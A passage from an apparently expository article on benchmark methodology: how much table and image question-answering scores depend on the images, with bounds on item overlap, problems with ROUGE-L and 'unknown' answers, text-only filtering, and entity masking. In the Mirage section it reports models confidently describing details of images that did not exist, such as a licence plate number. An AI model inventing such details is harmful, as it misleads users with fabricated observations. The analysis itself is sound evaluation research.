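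Faulty questions can't explain the whole difference. If 15.6% of the test questions were faulty and GPT-4o got all of them wrong, its score on the rest would be 42.40/0.844, or about 50%, which is still 7 points below the explicit score. With the slides' figure, it would be about 54%. Both estimates are upper limits, since a model can get a faulty question right by luck.

The two sets also contain different questions, and their subjects differ because the researchers set out to recast only explicit questions about certain kinds of picture, such as flags and logos. The paper doesn't report a matched comparison, which would take the same questions in both wordings, with "Cornell" and with a description of the logo, and run both without the pictures.

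One of Mathur and colleagues' examples shows how a model can answer 42% of questions about what pictures look like without seeing any. The table lists six counties on the coast of Kenya, and the question asks whether Mombasa or the county with a red, white and green striped flag had more people in 2009. Mombasa had 939,370, more than any of the others except Kilifi, so "Mombasa" is the right answer for four of the five counties that the flag could belong to. A model may also have learned in training which country or county has a given flag, in which case the description works almost as well as the name.

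Adding the pictures helped less than one would expect. On WikiTableQuestions, GPT-4o's score on visual questions rose by 5 points with interleaved pictures and 9 with screenshots, compared with 15 and 7 on explicit questions. On WikiSQL, the pictures raised scores on visual questions by about 15 points in either format.

### What two averages can show

On explicit questions, GPT-4o scored 57.45% without pictures and 72.47% with them interleaved. It may have answered some questions correctly without the pictures but incorrectly with them, so the 15-point difference between these averages doesn't establish that 15% of the questions needed the pictures.

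Let $f$ be the full-input score, $b$ the partial-input score and $x$ the share of questions that the model gets right both times. The share it gets right only with the full input is then $f - x$. Nobody has reported $x$, but it can't be larger than the smaller of the two scores. Nor can it be too small: if $f$ and $b$ add up to more than 1, the two groups of correct answers have to overlap by at least the excess. So

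$$\max(0,\ f+b-1) \;\le\; x \;\le\; \min(f,\ b).$$

Subtracting each limit from $f$ gives

$$\max(0,\ f-b) \;\le\; f-x \;\le\; \min(f,\ 1-b).$$

With $f = 0.7247$ and $b = 0.5745$, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right only with the pictures lies between 15.0% and 42.6%. The two extremes describe quite different situations:

| GPT-4o's answers | Largest overlap | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|
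| Right in both conditions | 57.5% | 29.9% |
| Right only with pictures | 15.0% | 42.6% |
| Right only without pictures | 0% | 27.5% |
| Wrong in both conditions | 27.5% | 0% |

Both columns have the same two averages. In the middle column, the pictures help on some questions and never hurt, while in the right column they help on nearly three times as many and hurt on more than a quarter. The actual split is presumably somewhere in between, since it would be odd if no question were too hard for GPT-4o both with and without the pictures. But losses can be large, since at least 46 answers to the WikiSQL implicit questions went from right to wrong.

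The same formula works with oracle names as the full input. For WikiTableQuestions:

| Questions | Right only with interleaved pictures | Right only with oracle names |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 15.0% to 42.6% | 30.4% to 42.6% |
| Answer-mention | 11.2% to 49.3% | 46.8% to 62.0% |
| Implicit | 0% to 29.2% | 13.7% to 29.2% |

The ranges in the right-hand column are narrower because the oracle scores are higher. When $f$ is at least $b$ and the two add up to more than 1, the width of the range is $1 - f$, the error rate with the full input. The formula also assumes that both scores come from the same questions. The right-hand column is more trustworthy in this respect because the no-image and oracle scores fit the same sample sizes, while most of the interleaved scores don't.

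The names made the difference for at least 46.8% of answer-mention questions, but possibly for as few as 13.7% of implicit ones. This supports the idea that implicit questions are often about something other than the pictured entities.

Narrowing the ranges further requires item-level results, which record which questions the model got right in each condition. These would give $x$ directly. They would also let someone check whether the questions GPT-4o answered without pictures are like the 38-points question or like the NASCAR drivers. Some image-benchmark builders use such records to remove questions that a text-only model can solve.

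Some of the changes in item-level results between two conditions will be noise, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second run. Running one condition twice would show how much. Item-level results also can't show whether GPT-4o used the logo if it answers the Cornell question correctly both with and without it. Testing that would require swapping the logo for another university's.

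### A metric that can't tell the floor from the ceiling

FeTaQA's answers are sentences, so Mathur and colleagues scored them with ROUGE-L, the longest-shared-sequence measure from the first section. These are GPT-4o's results:

| FeTaQA questions | No images | Interleaved | Oracle names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Answer-mention | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Implicit | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

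The supposed floor and ceiling are 0.02 apart for explicit questions, compared with 30 points on WikiTableQuestions. The interleaved score is above the ceiling for all three question types, which would mean that GPT-4o did better with images of entities than with their names. Llama 3 70B's ceiling on explicit questions (0.49) is below its floor (0.52).

The researchers think this happens because most of the words in a FeTaQA answer are unrelated to the hidden entity. In explicit questions, the model can also copy the entity's name. Suppose the office table has flags instead of country names, and someone asks when the Peru office opened and how many staff it has. The reference answer is "The Peru office opened in 2015 and has 25 staff." A model that reads the Kenya row by mistake writes "The Peru office opened in 2011 and has 40 staff." Eight of its ten words match in order, so it scores 0.8,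 the same as the first section's answer with the two cities swapped.

A little algebra shows how far this squeezes the scale. Suppose that correct answers have an average ROUGE-L of $r$ and wrong ones an average of $w$, in both conditions. A model with accuracy $a$ then has an average score of $w + a(r-w)$. If its accuracy is $a_0$ without the images and $a_1$ with the names, the difference between its two scores is

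$$(a_1 - a_0)(r - w).$$

A difference of 0.02 could be a gain of 5 points in accuracy if $r - w$ is 0.4, or 40 points if it is 0.05. The paper doesn't estimate $r - w$, so the names might matter very little, or they might matter more than they did on WikiTableQuestions.

The assumption that $r$ and $w$ stay the same is also doubtful. If a prompt leads a model to write in a style closer to the references, its score will rise even if it answers no more questions correctly. The sample prompt for the interleaved condition could have this effect because it includes an instruction to answer in a sentence, which the other two sample prompts lack, though the prompts used for FeTaQA may have differed from the samples.

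The paper also appears to contain clerical errors. For explicit questions, the appendix lists the same four text-overlap scores for Gemini without images as for Intern-VLM with screenshots. Two models are very unlikely to get the same four scores by chance.

Mathur and colleagues say that these metrics limit what anyone can infer from FeTaQA. A better score would measure only whether an answer contains the facts the question asks for. In the Peru example, those facts are 2015 and 25, which the answer from the Kenya row doesn't contain.

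## MMTabReal: a hand-written benchmark without the images

MMTabQA adds pictures to existing text tables, so many of its questions don't require a picture. MMTabReal starts from tables that already had images. Titiya, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) released the benchmark as *MMTBENCH*, then renamed it in a 2026 conference paper. Its 500 tables come from sources such as Wikipedia, Amazon and the Premier League's website, and average almost 24 images each. Besides faces, flags and logos, the images include charts and maps, which MMTabQA lacks.

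The researchers wrote the 4,021 questions themselves and checked one another's work. They say every question involves at least one image, directly or in an intermediate step. That should rule out questions like the one in MMTabQA about how many teams scored exactly 38 points.

### Do the questions need the images?

The paper's own examples suggest that some don't. One table ranks ten college football defences, with each team's logo next to its name. These are its four sample questions, slightly reworded:

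| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | What is the Stop Rate for the Fighting Illini? | 81.5% |
| Implicit | How many more drives did the top team with 6 games face than the top team with 4 games? | 32 |
| Answer-mention | Which team allowed exactly 1.21 points per drive? | James Madison |
| Visual | How many logos contain at least one of the team's initials? | 7 |

Only the last question requires a logo to answer. In the table, "Illinois" appears next to 81.5% and "James Madison" next to 1.21, and the 32 is 72 minus 40. The no-image prompt includes the statement that "all the entities have been removed", so the experimenters may have deleted the names along with the logos. Even then, a model could answer the implicit question from the games and drives columns alone.

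Another sample table lists former teams in the Indian Premier League, a cricket competition. The question is which team from South India debuted in 2011, and the answer is Kochi Tuskers Kerala. If the team column is empty, the row still contains "Kochi" and "2011", and a model can use knowledge of cricket to infer the team's name. The prompt instructs the model to deduce missing entities from context and real-world knowledge. The paper doesn't report how many of the 4,021 questions a reader could answer in either of these ways.

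### Scores by question type

Titiya and colleagues reused MMTabQA's input conditions. Five models answered without images and again with the images converted into text by hand, which is the oracle condition. Eight models, three of them also among the five, saw the images interleaved with the text. Some of the exact-match scores, in percent:

| Model and input | Answer-mention | Explicit | Implicit | Visual |
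|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, no images | 42.84 | 36.21 | 28.56 | 30.29 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, oracle | 59.74 | 60.77 | 43.67 | |
| GPT-4o Mini, no images | 38.99 | 33.97 | 24.14 | 27.00 |
| GPT-4o Mini, interleaved | 47.74 | 46.92 | 36.41 | 40.39 |
| GPT-4o Mini, oracle | 68.14 | 65.99 | 50.59 | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no images | 27.98 | 19.31 | 14.12 | 17.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, interleaved | 37.27 | 34.08 | 24.59 | 26.38 |
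| Gemini 2.0 Flash, oracle | 59.50 | 59.93 | 39.71 | |
| People, interleaved (393 questions) | 78.4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 79.9 |

Without the images, answer-mention questions were among the hardest in MMTabQA but the easiest in MMTabReal for all five models. Names printed next to logos would explain this, because a model that can read "James Madison" doesn't have to recognise the logo. Many names must have been missing, though, since the oracle text raised Mixtral's score on these questions by 17 points and GPT-4o Mini's by 29.

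Although Mixtral can't process images, it scored 42.84%, higher than every model that saw the interleaved images except GPT-4o Mini. Qwen3-VL came just after Mixtral, with 41.19%. On the other three question types, including questions about what the images look like, only GPT-4o Mini and Qwen3-VL did better with images than Mixtral did without them.

Without images, Mixtral also beat GPT-4o Mini on all four types. With the oracle text, GPT-4o Mini was ahead by 5 to 8 points, so Mixtral is probably not better at reading tables. The two models differed much more in how often they tried to answer.

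### Answering "unknown"

The no-image prompt lets a model reply "UNKNOWN" if it can't answer the question. Mixtral did so 12% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 46%. An "UNKNOWN" presumably scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

Dividing each model's accuracy by the share of questions it attempted gives its accuracy on those questions. The paper gives no overall exact-match score, so the third column below is the plain average over the four question types:

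| Model, no images | Answered "unknown" | Exact match, all questions | Exact match, attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12.1% | 34.5% | 39% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 46.0% | 31.0% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.5% | 26.4% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.0% | 19.8% | 32% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.2% | 18.6% | 29% |

Mixtral drops from first place to third. But the last column isn't a fair ranking either, because a model that attempts only the easy questions will look more accurate. Abstention also doesn't explain all the differences in score, since the two Gemini models abstained less often than GPT-4o Mini and still scored much lower.

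Guessing instead of answering "unknown" can raise a model's score substantially. Suppose two models, Bold and Cautious, answer 100 questions without images. Both answer the same 30 correctly. On each of the other 70, each model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. Bold always gives its guess, so its expected score is 30 + 14 = 44. Cautious answers "unknown" to all 70 and scores 30.

Now both models see the images, which raises the number of answers they know to 60. This time the prompt has no "unknown" option, so both guess on the other 40 and expect to get 8 of them right:

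| Model | No images, "unknown" allowed | With images, "unknown" not offered | Apparent gain from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 44 | 68 | 24 |
| Cautious | 30 | 68 | 38 |

Both models got the same 30 answers from the images. Cautious seems to depend on the images far more only because the rules changed between the two conditions.

MMTabReal has the same flaw. Its interleaved prompt doesn't mention "UNKNOWN" and states that all the answers are in the image. If GPT-4o Mini abstained on 46% of the answer-mention questions and would have guessed a tenth of those correctly, guessing would raise its no-image score by 4.6 points, about half of its 8.75-point gain from the images. But the no-image prompt included a worked example and the interleaved prompt didn't, which may have narrowed the gap.

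The simplest remedy is to require an answer in every condition. Bold and Cautious would then both score 44 without images. A partial-input baseline should include the points a model gets by luck. Abstention removes some of them, which makes the benchmark look more dependent on its images than it is.

The effect is probably largest on fact-verification questions, such as whether life expectancy in Ukraine ever fell below its starting point. If most of these have yes-or-no answers, random guessing would score about 50%. Without images, Mixtral scored 47.43% and GPT-4o Mini 44.75%, so neither score is evidence that the model used prior knowledge or inference.

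Forced answers mix knowledge with luck, and a model may refuse to guess anyway. Another option is to ask for an answer together with a probability $p$ that it is right, and to score the probability. The Brier score gives a penalty of $(p-1)^2$ for a right answer and $p^2$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

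which is smallest when $p = q$. Bold and Cautious would both do best to report 1 on the 30 questions they know and 0.2 on the other 70, for an average penalty of $0.7 \times 0.16 = 0.112$. If Bold claimed to be 60% sure of its guesses, its average penalty would double to 0.224.

This measures both how accurately a model answers and how well it estimates its own accuracy. To separate the two, researchers could use the reported probabilities only to rank each model's answers, then score the same share of top-ranked answers for every model. The 54% of Mixtral's answers with the highest reported probabilities would be a much better match for the 54% that GPT-4o Mini attempted.

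### The fall from 62.72 to 38.85

Titiya and colleagues report that the best no-image score was 62.72% on MMTabQA and 38.85% on MMTabReal. They take this as a sign that models could infer MMTabQA's missing entities more easily. The comparison is poor evidence for that explanation, but the explanation is plausible, since MMTabQA's builders selected popular entities, and nobody can guess the shape of a missing sales chart from general knowledge.

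The two scores come from different models, GPT-4o on MMTabQA and Mixtral on MMTabReal. The source of the first score, 62.72%, is also unclear. Mathur and colleagues don't report it, and GPT-4o's eight no-image scores on their short-answer questions from WikiTableQuestions and WikiSQL average about 52%. An earlier version of the MMTabReal paper gave the second score as 37.46%.

Mixtral and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered questions from both benchmarks without images, which allows a same-model comparison. These are their substring-match scores, in percent:

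| Model and question type | MMTabQA, from WikiTableQuestions | MMTabQA, from WikiSQL | MMTabReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, explicit | 26.56 | 23.42 | 40.70 |
| Mixtral, answer-mention | 9.90 | 17.71 | 46.31 |
| Mixtral, implicit | 30.26 | 28.88 | 33.46 |
| Mixtral, visual | 20.2 | 19.2 | 34.48 |
| Gemini, explicit | 40.99 | 39.14 | 20.92 |
| Gemini, answer-mention | 27.38 | 28.71 | 27.39 |
| Gemini, implicit | 48.95 | 62.22 | 15.29 |
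| Gemini, visual | 31.4 | 28 | 13.84 |

Without images, Mixtral scored higher on MMTabReal than on these two parts of MMTabQA, while Gemini scored much lower on MMTabReal, except on answer-mention questions. Mixtral scored higher on the HybridQA part of MMTabQA than on MMTabReal for three of the four question types, but there it also had passages of text describing the missing entities.

Abstention could explain some of the disagreement. MMTabQA's sample prompt has no "unknown" option, so moving to MMTabReal would lower Gemini's score more than Mixtral's. But abstention can't explain all of the disagreement. If Gemini abstained on 36% of the implicit questions, its accuracy on those it attempted was only about 24%, half its score on the implicit questions from WikiTableQuestions.

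The prompts differ in other ways too. MMTabQA gave models four or eight worked examples, the table's title and an instruction to reason step by step before answering. MMTabReal gave one example and asked for the final answer with no explanation. MMTabQA's numbered tags also show which cells held the same entity, while MMTabReal's prompt doesn't mention such tags.

Mathur and colleagues use "substring match" in the usual sense, giving credit if the response contains the reference answer. Titiya and colleagues describe the reverse, giving credit if the reference answer contains the response. If the reference is "Kochi Tuskers Kerala", the response "The team was Kochi Tuskers Kerala" gets credit only under the usual rule, and "Kochi" gets credit only under the reverse.

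The MMTabReal scores may not follow the description. An exact match is also a substring match, so the substring score should never be lower than the exact-match score for the same answers. But on answer-mention questions without images, GPT-4o Mini scores 38.99% for exact match and 38.40% for substring match. The answers may have been normalised differently for the two measures, or the figures may come from different runs.

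A fair comparison would run the same models on both benchmarks, and would need several models because Mixtral and Gemini give opposite results. It should use the same number of examples, placeholders, table titles and rule about "unknown" for both, and score every answer with one program. It should also compare results within each question type, because about 25% of MMTabQA's questions are answer-mention but only 9% of MMTabReal's are. Restricting both sets to one kind of image, such as logos, would remove the effect of the charts and maps.

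Each model would also need an oracle score on both benchmarks. A lower no-image score can mean that the missing entities are harder to guess or that the questions involve harder arithmetic. In Titiya and colleagues' comparison, the oracle score also fell, from 78.54% to 65.95%. Missing images can't have caused that drop, but the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-4o Mini may have.

### Newer models

The newest models in the 2026 version of the paper are Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 27B, both well behind the current frontier. Neither has a no-image score. No later model appears to have a published result on MMTabReal, with or without the images, so nobody knows how many of the questions a current model could answer from the text alone.

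Qwen3-VL's results also need checking. The paper lists the same eight exact-match and substring scores for it with interleaved images as with a screenshot of the whole table, so one set is probably a copying error. The scores by table type have a more serious problem. On four of the eight types, including maps and visualisations, six models' interleaved exact-match scores are all exactly 2.00 points below their screenshot scores. Separate measurements would not differ by a constant amount, and the paper doesn't explain it. Apart from Qwen3-VL's, the scores by question type show no such pattern, but a rerun with published item-level answers would be a much safer basis for conclusions about any of these models.

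## Image benchmarks filtered with text-only models

MMTabQA and MMTabReal report no-image scores but keep every question. On more general image benchmarks, a high no-image score has often led designers to remove the questions that a model can answer from the text alone. These benchmarks mostly use multiple-choice questions, and their images range from photographs to charts and diagrams.

### MMStar and MMMU-Pro

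Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, tested 22 text-only language models on six image benchmarks. One was MMMU, which has college-level questions about charts, maps, chemical structures and other pictures. Without the pictures, Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU, where random guessing scores 22.1%. On the science questions of ScienceQA, it scored 68.9%, against 24.2% for guessing. Some questions didn't need a picture, such as one asking for the capital of Nebraska and another asking for the shape of "the round dirt circle".

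The researchers also suspected that some vision-language models had seen the questions in training. To estimate this leakage, they took each model's score without images and subtracted the score of the text model it was built on. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, 17.9 points more than its text model, Mixtral 8x7B, which scored 25.7%. But Mixtral scored 35.1% when its prompt included two worked examples, which reduce refusals and badly formatted answers. About half of the apparent leakage may therefore be due to Mixtral refusing to answer or formatting its answers badly.

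To build MMStar, Chen, Li and colleagues ran eight text-only models on 22,401 questions and kept the 11,607 that at most two of the eight answered correctly. Three experts then chose 1,500 of these by hand, checking that each answer depended on the picture.

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng et al., 2024) filtered MMMU with four text-only models, which had to answer even when their responses stated that the image was needed. One question asked for the five stages of a virus infection shown in a figure. Llama 3 70B wrote that it could not see the image, then correctly chose the option that listed the stages in their standard order.

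| | MMStar | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only models | 8 | 4 |
| Tries per question | 1 | 10 |
| Rule for removing a question | At least 3 models answer correctly | At least 3 models answer correctly in more than half of their tries |
| Final size | 1,500 | 1,730 |
| Chance of removal if all models guess among four options | 32% | Under 0.01% |

The last row assumes that every guess is independent. MMStar's rule would then discard nearly a third of the questions even if every model only guessed. The repeated tries in MMMU-Pro almost eliminate this problem, but its rule also keeps any question that only two of the four models can reliably answer.

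On the finished MMStar, the 22 text-only models scored between 7.2% and 26.4%, compared with 24.6% for random guessing. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that the questions depend on the pictures. But eight of these models were used to filter the questions, and the filter kept only those that at most two of the eight answered correctly. Their average therefore can't exceed 25% unless their answers change. The other 14 models are a fairer test, but they were all smaller than the open-weight models in the filter and probably had less knowledge.

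MMMU-Pro changed more than the selection of questions. Human experts, with help from GPT-4o, increased the number of options from four to ten, and annotators made a second version in which the whole question is a screenshot or photograph. Scores with the pictures, in percent:

| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU validation set | 69.1 | 68.3 | 22.1 |
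| Filtered, four options | 64.7 | 63.7 | 24.9 |
| Filtered, ten options | 54.0 | 55.0 | 12.8 |
| Ten options, as a screenshot or photograph | 49.7 | 48.0 | 12.4 |

The filtered questions lowered GPT-4o's score by only 4.4 points, and most of the total drop came from the other two changes. Fewer lucky guesses explain part of the 10.7-point drop from four options to ten. The correction for guessing used earlier for WikiTableQuestions implies that GPT-4o knew about 53% of the answers with four options. If it had known the same 53% with ten options and guessed the rest, it would have scored 59%. It may have lost the remaining five points because it had been ruling out weak options in the four-option version, or because some of the new options were confusing.

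### Training on the test set

Both filters rely on prompted models, which can only use what they already know. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that designers should also find out what a model could learn from the test questions themselves. Their method is a form of cross-validation:

1. Remove the images and split the questions at random into five parts, called folds.
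2. Train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four of the folds.
3. Test it on the fifth. Each question gets a bias score, which is the probability the model gives to the correct option. If the answer is a number, the score is partial credit for how close the model came.
4. Repeat until every fold has been the held-out one.
5. Average the bias scores, and compare the result with the same model's average before training.

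The model is never scored on a question it trained on, so it can't succeed by memorising answers, but it can learn patterns that the questions share. In VSI-Bench, a benchmark about videos of rooms, more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2. A model trained on four folds learns to answer 2, and every held-out question with that answer gets a high bias score. In CV-Bench, some questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, and a bookcase was the closer object in none of the 42 that mentioned one.

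A prompted model has no way of knowing this, because no single question reveals that 2 is a common answer or that books tend to be in front. GPT-3.5 missed TAT-QA's "2019" shortcut for the same reason. These are the averages that Brown and colleagues report without images:

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, prompted | Qwen2-7B, trained on other folds | Gain | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | |
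| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The GPT-4o column gives ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. VSI-Bench and CV-Bench gained most from training, and both generate their questions from templates, which makes regular patterns likely. Training barely improved Qwen2-7B on MMMU, but GPT-4o answered more than half of the questions without the images, presumably from knowledge that the smaller model lacked. A designer who ran only one of the two tests would have missed the problem on one of these benchmarks.

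Several questions can be about the same video, so some of what the model learns may be specific to one room. Keeping all questions about a room in the same fold reduced the gain on VSI-Bench only slightly, to 17.0 points.

Brown and colleagues suggest that, instead of deleting a question with a high bias score, the designer can rewrite it, vary the answers or accept the bias. A designer who does delete questions removes those with the highest scores, retrains the model on the rest, and repeats the process, because each removal changes which answers are common. For example, removing every counting question with the answer 2 could make 3 the best guess.

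For VSI-Bench, the researchers first tried filters written by hand for each question type, which removed 54% of the questions. On the remaining questions, a video model that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 similar questions scored 32.0 without the video, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with it, down from 57.1. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the choice of questions mattered. The automatic method widened the gap less, to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

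The pruning didn't remove all the patterns. On the remaining questions, fine-tuning still raised the model's score without the video by 11.7 points. For five other models, the gap changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points, as one would expect if they had never learned the patterns. Pruning MMMU in the same way did no better than removing questions at random.

### Answering without the picture in 2026

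Newer models do well without images on benchmarks that designers had already filtered. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from several benchmarks but left the prompts unchanged, so the prompts still referred to a picture. MedXpertQA-MM has medical questions and MicroVQA has questions about microscope images. Accuracy in percent:

| Benchmark and model | No images | With images |
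|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 |

Guessing would score about 25% on this four-option version of MMMU-Pro and about 20% on the other two, which have up to five options. All nine no-image scores are well above these rates. On 200 questions about pictures that didn't exist, the models described details of the missing picture, without expressing doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave a Texas license plate number.

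Asadi and colleagues emphasise that, for every model and benchmark they tested, the no-image score was larger than the gain from adding images. This is less striking for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark whose test questions have yes-or-no answers, because random guessing already scores 50% and images can add at most another 50 points.

The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. They infer that the model has two modes of operation, one of which uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. The result doesn't establish this, because the new prompt also asked the model to write a reason for its choice. Still, a filter that explicitly asks the model to guess can miss questions that the same model answers correctly under the ordinary prompt.

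The most extreme result came from Asadi and colleagues, who trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every vision-language model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. As with VSI-Bench, the model had learned patterns linking the benchmark's questions to their answers, so a good score on ReXVQA is weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

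Other medical studies show which parts of the text help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, gave open-weight models different parts of 7,706 questions from six benchmarks. They then built a filtered and repaired set of 1,000 questions from three of the six. Average accuracy in percent:

| Input | Six benchmarks | Filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63 | 26.59 |
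| Question and options | 53.96 | 5.21 |
| Image and options | 43.84 | 28.47 |
| Options only | 29.71 | 12.33 |

On the original benchmarks, removing the image lowered scores by less than 9 points, while removing the question lowered them by nearly 19. The case description in a medical question often points to the diagnosis by itself, and a doctor would use it too. Correct answers based on the options alone are more suspicious. On MedThinkVQA, one of the six benchmarks, a program trained to guess from the options and some information about their form and source scored 57.78%, compared with 20% by chance.

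How much the image matters depends on what it shows. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,579 questions with images from Japanese licensing exams for healthcare workers. Without the images, the commercial models scored 7.6 points lower on questions with clinical photographs and 9.2 points lower on those with radiology scans. They scored between 24 and 38 points lower on questions with charts, graphs and tables, and on those with chemical structures. The text of a question may suggest what a scan shows by describing the patient's symptoms, but it rarely includes the numbers in a table.

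The loss ranged by profession from 5.7 points for physicians to 39.8 for public health nurses. The figure for nurses is less certain because their published scores are consistent with a total of only 36 questions.

Xun and colleagues also recorded whether each model answered each question correctly with and without the images, information that is missing from MMTabQA. The GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models answered 22% to 28% of questions correctly only with the images and less than 6% only without them. Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model, gained 0.3 points overall from the images, because it got 8.3% of questions right only with them and 8.0% right only without them.

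Results from smaller studies are similarly mixed. In *SurgCheck* (2026), a fine-tuned model's score on questions about surgical actions fell only from 79.4 to 72.6 without the images. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model trained only on text got 56 of 100 questions about pathology slides right with the correct slides and 65 with the slides shuffled, a difference that could easily be chance on so few questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared ten domains and found that images raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points. Its explanation is that when images add little to the text in the training data, a model can do almost as well in training by ignoring them, so training does little to make the model use them.

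### Objections to filtering

One objection to filtering is that it fits a benchmark to the weaknesses of the models used as filters. Asadi and colleagues' method, B-Clean, is especially open to this objection because it removes every question that any of the models under comparison answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance for five options. This doesn't show that GPT-5.1 reads microscope images worse than chance, because the remaining questions are all ones it got wrong without the images. If it ignored the images and repeated those answers, it would score zero.

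The researchers reply that these scores are only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering. Even that comparison can be fragile. On the filtered MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 68.2% to 67.1%, a difference of about five questions. Filtering with one group of models and comparing another would avoid the direct penalty, but models that share training data may still share weaknesses.

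The choice of filter also affects which questions are flagged. Brown and colleagues compared the VSI-Bench questions flagged by Qwen2-7B with those flagged by a simpler program that used hand-written features. Only 68 of the 200 questions Qwen2-7B flagged were among the program's 1,000, compared with about 39 expected by chance. They conclude that no single pruned set is the correct one.

Filtering can also remove good questions. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 58% of the time, so B-Clean would remove more than half of a sound benchmark. It removed 75% of MMMU-Pro. Even a question that a model answers from real knowledge may be a fair, easy question for a benchmark meant to test medicine as well as vision.

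Filtering may keep worse questions than it removes. Models tend to get faulty questions wrong with or without the image, so a filter that keeps the questions they miss will tend to keep the faulty ones. Wang and colleagues classified 70 errors on questions from their filtered set and attributed 29 to the question or its data. The text-only score on this set was 5.21%, far below chance, and the models did slightly better when the question text was missing. Both scores make sense if the filter favoured questions whose text points to a wrong answer.

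The best reply is to repair questions instead of deleting them. In many medical questions, the correct option was the longest or most specific. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite the options of 306 such questions to remove this clue while keeping the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.58 points, and the models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.47 points more often. The researchers acknowledge that some of the drop may have occurred because the new options were more plausible. But the repaired questions still test the same medical point. Medical experts who checked 150 edits of this and similar kinds judged 142 valid.

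A text-only filter also can't detect shortcuts that involve the image, just as a hypothesis-only model couldn't use the paired code words added to SNLI. Brown and colleagues accept this limit. Medical images often contain arrows, circles or labels that point to the answer. When Wang and colleagues removed such hints from 200 images, some models lost 3 to 4 points of accuracy and others barely changed. The designer has to change the image to address shortcuts of this kind. VQA v2, an older benchmark, pairs each question with two images that have different answers, which is the same idea as changing a premise or a table cell.

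Finally, a filter becomes outdated as models improve. MMMU-Pro was filtered with models from 2024, but models from 2026 score 45% to 50% on it without the images. Some of those questions were probably answerable without images from the start. Asadi and colleagues recommend private or regularly updated benchmarks. Keeping a benchmark private prevents contamination, but it can't stop models from learning more medicine or getting better at guessing what a picture shows. The alternative is to keep the full set, as Xun and colleagues did, and run every new model on it with and without the images. This takes twice as many runs, but the no-image baseline then always comes from the model being tested.

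## News passages and financial statements with the names removed

Entity masking hides the names in questions that a model can answer from memory, whereas filtering removes those questions. A placeholder such as "Country A" reveals less than the descriptions in MMTabQA's visual questions, although the surrounding text or table may still reveal what it stands for. Researchers have masked names in news stories, where the model must find a missing name, and in financial statements, where it must make a forecast.

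### Shuffled markers in news stories

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, wanted a reading test large enough to train neural networks on. They collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the *Daily Mail*, both of which summarise their stories in a few bullet points. They blanked out one name or other entity in each bullet point, and the model had to find the missing entity in the article. This produced more than a million questions automatically.

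Some of these questions didn't require the article. One was "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?", and a program that knew only which words tend to follow each other in the *Daily Mail* would answer "cancer". The researchers therefore used software to replace every entity in the article and question with a marker, with the same marker for every mention of the same person or thing. Their example is a story about the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson:

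| | Original | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says. | producer X will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says. |
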